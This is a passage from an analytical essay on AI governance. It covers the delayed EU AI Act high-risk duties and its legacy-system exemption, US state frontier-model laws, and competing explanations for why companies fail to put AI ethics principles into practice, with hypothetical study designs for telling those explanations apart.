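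That last claim is hard to accept for the people affected in the meantime. A woman rejected by an unfair ranking tool in early 2027 won't have the protections the original timetable promised. Digital rights groups opposed the package partly for this reason. There is a good case for waiting until companies know what to do and somebody can check that they do it, but the people harmed by the delay had no part in causing it.

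In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the law from the opposite direction. She had already argued that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. If she is right about the duties, companies will face the same excessive burden in December 2027. Both sides could be partly right, since a delay postpones the rules' benefits and burdens without improving either. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Haynes, a professor of public policy, attributes the changes to a wider political debate about innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

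The amendments also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main system, and the Commission now has to write equivalent requirements under the separate law on machines by August 2028. More small companies can now use a simpler quality management system. Presumably Raposo would have liked more changes of this kind, and digital rights groups would have liked fewer.

The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Because the exemption covers a system's type and model, the hiring company could sell one copy of its tool to another employer in November 2027 and then sell identical copies to hundreds more without meeting the new requirements.

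Software rarely stays the same for long, so the exemption may expire quickly for many products. It could still discourage companies from fixing unfair tools. If retraining the tool to treat older applicants fairly counts as a significant change, the company would have to meet all the duties as soon as it fixed the problem, but would keep its exemption if it left the tool alone.

### State laws for frontier developers

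Three American states have laws that use a different method and cover a different part of the industry, large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems).

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.
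- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish a framework, but have only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require a yearly audit by an independent outsider, which no other state had required before.

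The EU specifies what the maker of a high-risk system must achieve, while US states mostly require a developer to write down what it will do, publish it and keep to it. The states' approach lets them enforce a company's own promises, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not. It also avoids waiting for standards, because each developer writes its own.

The weakness, as Google's pledge on weapons revealed, is that a company can stay out of trouble by promising less. The state laws limit this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, but a developer can still cover a subject with a sentence that promises little. Illinois's auditors will help if they examine whether a framework is any good. If they only check that the developer followed it, a weak framework would pass, much as happened with the hiring company's certificate.

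These laws also wouldn't help a rejected job applicant, because they cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and leave discrimination and everyday transparency to other laws. Their duties apply only to the developer, not to a hospital that adapts a frontier model to rank nurses.

### What can be known before enforcement

Nobody can yet say whether the AI Act makes high-risk systems fairer, because no company has had to follow its rules on them. The Act is more specific than the guidelines on oversight, records and responsibility, but less demanding on fairness and the environment. Its postponement shows that a binding date means little if the standards and inspectors aren't ready. The next risk is weak enforcement, as in New York City, which barely enforced Local Law 144 after it took effect.

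Companies may have started to change before they had to. A firm that expected the duties in August 2026 may have hired lawyers, begun to keep logs and dropped its riskiest product, and it probably didn't undo all of that when the date moved. Researchers could study this now, though they would learn more from dated documents than from interviews, because companies tend to say they were well prepared.

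Because the law exempts older systems, researchers have an unusual chance to measure its effect. They could send the same invented applications to 40 ranking tools launched in the six months before 2 December 2027 and 40 launched in the six months after. If women's shortlisting rate averaged 75% of men's in the first group and 85% in the second, the law would be one plausible reason for the difference.

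Other companies would launch early too, because those with the worst tools have the most reason to. The later tools would then look better even if the law had improved nothing. To correct for this, the researchers would also need results for tools from 2026 and early 2027, before the deadline began to affect launch dates. They would have to start testing soon, because once a maker updates or withdraws a tool, they can no longer test how it treated people before the law applied.

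## Is a failure to implement the right diagnosis?

Anyone who says that companies fail to implement their AI principles assumes that everyone knows what the principles require and companies only have to do it. Researchers disagree about this. Some think developers lack the institutions that made similar principles work in medicine, and others think they lack detailed instructions. Some critics suspect that many companies never meant to change. Still others reject the assumption itself, because they think people work out what ethics requires while they build a system, not beforehand. These explanations call for different remedies.

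### Missing institutions

Mittelstadt argues that principles influenced medicine because of the profession around them, and that AI developers have no comparable profession. He identified four differences between the two fields in 2019, and the table compares them with the situation at the end of 2026.

| | Medicine | AI development in 2019 | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common aims and duties | Doctors have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the patient's interests first | The main duty of this kind is to shareholders | Little change |
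| Professional history and norms | Detailed codes, revised over generations | Short, theoretical codes from engineering associations | Still no single profession |
| Proven methods | Ethics committees, precedents, institutional policies | Methods tried mostly in universities | Many more tools and standards, but little evidence that they work |
| Legal accountability | Malpractice suits, loss of licence | Little, apart from areas such as data protection | New laws with fines, though the EU's main duties haven't started |

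The lack of a common aim is probably the hardest of these to fix. A doctor and a patient may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to recover. With a tool that ranks job applicants, the applicant wants an interview, the employer wants a good shortlist with little effort, and the vendor wants to sell the tool to more employers. None of the companies involved works for the applicant. In Mittelstadt's view, this makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative.

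Legal accountability has changed the most. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to users and to the people whose data a system uses. The EU's AI Act partly does this, but the duties it imposes are more like a manufacturer's than a doctor's. A hiring company can still choose the cheaper of two legally compliant versions of a ranking tool, even if the other is better for applicants.

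An optimist could reply that AI is young. The Asilomar principles are less than ten years old, and medical ethics took much longer to develop. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and had a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty to help patients. Respect for patients' own choices came later. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments came in 1947, after the crimes of Nazi doctors. Abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to the US National Research Act in 1974 and the Belmont Report in 1978. The standard book on the four medical principles appeared in 1979, 132 years after the first American code.

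The Tuskegee study supports both sides. It continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, so medicine had its own gap between principles and practice. But it also supports Mittelstadt's main point, because the code did not stop the researchers.

Over time, AI developers may build up precedents and tested methods, and courts may become stricter, but time alone won't make applicants and employers want the same thing. Other professions manage without a shared aim. For example, a client may want a cheap bridge, but an engineer who certifies an unsafe one can lose her licence. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with face recognition for the police. A licence could protect a developer who objects to a launch, because she could tell her manager that approving it might end her career. Deciding who needs a licence would be difficult, though,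 because large teams of people with different training build AI systems, and often nobody on the team understands the whole system.

### Missing detail

Another explanation is that developers have principles but not enough detail to apply them. In medicine, doctors and ethics committees have added this detail case by case.

For example, doctors turn the principle of respect for autonomy into a rule that they must get a patient's informed consent before surgery. An unconscious accident victim can't consent, so they add an exception for emergencies. Then another unconscious patient arrives with a card refusing blood transfusions, and they have to narrow the exception. After enough cases like these, a new doctor can usually follow hospital policy without going back to the principle.

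*Ethics as a service* compares AI principles to a constitution, which nobody expects to regulate medical appliances directly because legislation does that. The principles likewise need methods and tools under them, so on this view it is a mistake to complain that they are vague. The paper's researchers had surveyed the existing tools and concluded that almost all were either too flexible or too strict. Tools that are too flexible let a company choose whichever definition of fairness suits it, while tools that are too strict ignore the differences between settings such as hospitals and schools.

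The researchers based a compromise on cloud computing, where one company runs the servers and its customers build their own software on them. An independent board would write an ethical code together with the people affected, approve a list of tools and audit the company. The company's staff would decide what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list and publish their reasons. For the ranking tool, the board might approve three measures of fairness. The company could choose any of them, but it couldn't make up another to suit its tool. The researchers acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this would work in practice. Digital Catapult, a British innovation organisation where several of them had worked, was trying out part of the scheme.

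Schiff and colleagues describe more ordinary obstacles. Engineers tend to think about physical harm from a single product, while social scientists may use concepts too vague to program, or may propose economy-wide reforms that no engineer could carry out. Technical staff often work apart from the people who consider a system's wider effects. There are also so many tools that nobody has time to compare them. Universities don't prepare people for this work either. A review of around 200 courses on AI and data science found that little more than one in ten mentioned ethics in the syllabus or course description.

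As a remedy, Schiff and colleagues recommend better training and a broad impact assessment. Their model is IEEE 7010, a standard that covers twelve areas of human well-being, including health, work and the environment. A team considers how its system could affect each area, consults users and other people affected, chooses indicators it can measure, and keeps measuring them after launch. In one of their examples, AI helps to restore forests. The lesson, as Gupta (2021) summarises it in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, is that a team should consider the needs of Indigenous communities as well as how much carbon the trees absorb.

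More detailed guidance would clearly help some teams, but a lack of detail can't be the whole explanation. In recent interviews, some engineers could name the safeguards they wanted but couldn't introduce them. Amsterdam's welfare department had about as much guidance as any team could use, and its Smart Check still failed.

Adding detail to a principle also means making moral choices that agreement on the principle doesn't settle. More cases and training can help two managers who misunderstand each other, but if they want different things, a precedent helps only if whoever set it had the authority to do so. Schiff and colleagues come close to admitting this when they say guidance is the most challenging part of their proposal because no list could match every harm to a fix.

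### Interests and power

Critics of the AI industry are less charitable. They say companies publish principles because doing so costs little and helps to keep regulators away, and they call this ethics washing. Morley and colleagues list related practices that the philosopher Luciano Floridi has named. "Ethics shopping" means choosing principles to justify what a company already does. The hiring company would be doing this if it found that its tool shortlists women much less often than men, and then adopted a charter that doesn't mention discrimination. "Ethics shirking" means doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring the company less benefit, for example in a country where rejected applicants rarely sue.

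Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the broadest attack. He calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless:

- They are meaningless because companies can define the words to fit products they have already planned. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability.
- They are isolated because the technology industry and the universities that train its engineers largely ignore ethics. Munn cites interviews at five companies where everybody agreed that ethics was important, but nobody said that their development practices took it into account.
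- They are toothless because nobody pays a penalty for breaking them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but the council would have had no power to stop one.

O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, makes the last point more bluntly: "There is no legal demand to be ethical."

Munn goes further and calls principles a "dangerous distraction". He would rather people spent their limited money and attention studying how AI contributes to oppression, or doing concrete work on accuracy and auditing.

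This explanation could hold even if no one is dishonest. If companies kept the easy promises and let the harder ones lapse, the results would look much like the scores on the White House commitments.

Defenders reply that guidelines were never meant to decide individual cases, as Munn expects them to. A guideline can require each team to choose a measure of fairness and explain its choice, though it can't prescribe one measure for every product because the measures conflict. The lack of penalties is a reason to add some, and legislators can base a law on guidelines, as the EU partly did. Munn's alternative also needs principles. An auditor who discovers that a tool shortlists women half as often as men needs some idea of fairness to call this a defect.

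Some critics of ethics washing have become suspicious of ethics in general, a tendency that Elettra Bietti called "ethics bashing" in a 2020 paper. When a company misuses the word "fair", we have reason to distrust it, but the question of what is fair is still worth asking.

Munn is right that a principle with no consequences attached is easy to ignore. His claim about distraction is harder to support. To prove it, someone would have to show that the money spent on charters would otherwise have paid for audits, or that binding laws would have come sooner without them. The EU adopted its AI Act seven years after the Asilomar conference, so the charters didn't prevent regulation there, though they may have delayed it.

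Asking what a company "really" wants is also misleading. Schiff and colleagues describe companies as coalitions of people who cooperate and compete. The marketing department may want a charter for the company's reputation, while an engineer wants it so that she can quote it in meetings, so the same charter can be both ethics washing and a sincere commitment. According to Gupta, a later version of Schiff and colleagues' paper added misaligned incentives to its list of causes, which brings it closer to the critics' explanation.

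### A wrong picture of ethics

All three explanations assume that principles come first and are then only partly carried out in practice. Other researchers think this is a poor description of how people make ethical decisions.

Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to two popular remedies, which are giving developers clear rules they can simply follow and buying in advice from ethics "experts". They argue that both treat ethics as one more technical specification, often to speed up the adoption of AI or make people trust it. They want developers, the people affected and specialists from several disciplines to work out together what a principle means in a particular setting. They recognise that a small company can't organise this alone, so they propose shared platforms to support the process. Their work was part of a German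 medical AI programme with nine research projects and four platforms on matters such as regulation and responsible innovation.

Alpsancar (*What is AI Ethics?*, 2023) similarly divides companies' self-regulation into setting rules, following them and checking compliance, and argues that all three need constant reflection. The team with the ranking tool may follow its five-point rule for years before someone questions the rule.

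Ethical choices also arise in work that nobody thinks of as involving ethics. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, give the example of an AI agent that adds a feature to software. The agent also decides how long the feature keeps people's data, whether it writes personal details to a log, and whether a blind person can use the new screen. A developer then approves the whole change, and perhaps nobody made any of these choices deliberately. A privacy principle won't help a developer who doesn't notice that the change affects privacy.

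### Fourteen people working against trafficking

Most studies of the gap between principles and practice take place in commercial companies, where the profit motive is an obvious explanation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, chose a field where people share a moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking. They found that people with sincere commitments still disagreed about what counted as responsible.

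They trace a concern through four "moments", which can influence one another. Comparing two participants shows how these work. N's organisation built a chatbot that gives information to possible victims of exploitation. E gathers intelligence from sources including the dark web, a part of the internet designed for anonymity.

1. **Perception** is about what people recognise as a problem. N imagines a user whose abuser is looking over their shoulder, so any trace of the conversation is dangerous. To E, digital traces are a way to find victims.
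2. **Judgement** is about how they weigh the problem against others. N's team had long discussions about whether to connect users with human advocates, because this would mean passing on sensitive information. E considers strict data protection "kind of a hindrance to the cause" and thinks the seriousness of exploitation justifies collecting a lot of data.
3. **Situated action** is about what people do within the limits of their jobs. N rejects the industry's habit of launching first and fixing problems later. E relies on several layers of validation and leaves the final decision to the courts.
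4. **Socio-technical materialisation** is about what ends up in the system or the rules for using it. N's chatbot has no user accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. E has procedures for labelling, auditing and validating data. These help to make the data reliable, but they don't settle whether anyone should have collected it.

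A charter with a privacy principle would not resolve this disagreement, because E also accepts a duty of privacy but understands it as protecting the data E already holds.

A concern can disappear at any of these moments. One participant, an investigator, said almost nothing when the researchers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. Another, who was developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it but had no money or mandate to do so. Ethics training might help the investigator notice the risk of profiling, but the developer had already noticed a problem and needed resources to address it.

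The study is small, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel don't claim that it represents the field. They found six participants through professional contacts and five through other interviewees. They relied on what participants said about their work and did not observe it. They also interviewed no survivors or workers, so they can't show whose judgement served victims better. *Governing AI through interaction* also describes an interplay between principles, company plans and everyday actions, but it too relies on interviews, in this case fifty with people involved in AI governance in Russia.

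Some of the differences may not be a problem. A detective and a support worker have different jobs, and it would be worrying if they handled data in the same way. Money also remains a possible explanation, despite the choice of field. A participant who worked on supply-chain monitoring software said "we still need to drive revenue first", and another said that a charity's real customer is its donor.

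The main difficulty with this approach is that reflection has no natural end, but the hiring company has to launch its tool or cancel it. A rejected applicant also can't check whether the team reflected well. If every principle needs a fresh discussion in each setting, a company can defend almost any result by saying it held the discussion. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves warn of "participation washing". They want teams to document their assumptions, the concerns people raised and the alternatives they rejected, and they want affected communities' knowledge to influence decisions. These are procedures too, so the disagreement is more about how early procedures should begin than about whether to have them.

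### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, and each may be right about different companies. They still lead us to expect different things.

| If the main cause is... | we should expect that... | and it would be surprising if... |
|---|---|---|
| Missing institutions | conduct improves once developers answer to courts, inspectors or licensing boards | developers under such rules did no better than others |
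| Missing detail | better guidance and training help, even with the same managers and budget | well-trained teams with clear instructions kept launching flawed tools |
| Interests and power | companies keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones | they kept expensive promises that nobody could check |
| A wrong picture of ethics | committed people with the same guidance notice different problems | people from different institutions agreed as soon as the guidance was detailed |

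Companies' interests and a lack of detail are easy to confuse as causes of broken promises, because a promise that is cheap to keep is often clear as well. To separate the two, researchers could look for one safeguard that is clear but expensive and another that is cheap but unclear. Suppose 50 companies promise to have a recruiter phone every rejected applicant and to use a suitable measure of fairness. The phone calls are easy to understand but take a lot of staff time. Choosing a measure may take only a few meetings, but it is hard to know which one is suitable. If most companies dropped the calls but chose their measures carefully, cost would be the more likely explanation. If they made the calls but chose their measures badly, they probably needed better guidance.

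An experiment could separate detail from authority. Researchers might divide 400 product teams at random into four groups of 100. One group would get detailed guidance and training, another an ethics lead with the power to delay a launch, the third both, and the fourth neither. The researchers would then count the teams that fixed a serious flaw before launch:

| | No new guidance | Detailed guidance and training |
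|---|---|---|
| No power to delay a launch | 30 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Power to delay a launch | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

In these invented results, guidance alone made hardly any difference, and a difference of three teams could easily be due to chance. But guidance helped a good deal once somebody had the power to act on it. A company that tried only the training would wrongly conclude that guidance is useless.

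A third study could test whether institutions shape what people notice, which the other two would not. Researchers would describe N's chatbot to 60 police analysts, 60 support workers and 60 commercial developers with no stake in the product, and ask them to list its ethical problems. Half of each group, chosen at random, would first read the same detailed guideline on privacy. If police analysts who had read it still rarely mentioned the abuser looking over the user's shoulder, while support workers usually did, that would support Do-Ngoc and Carmel's explanation. If reading the guideline made the three groups' lists nearly identical, missing detail in guidelines would be the better explanation.
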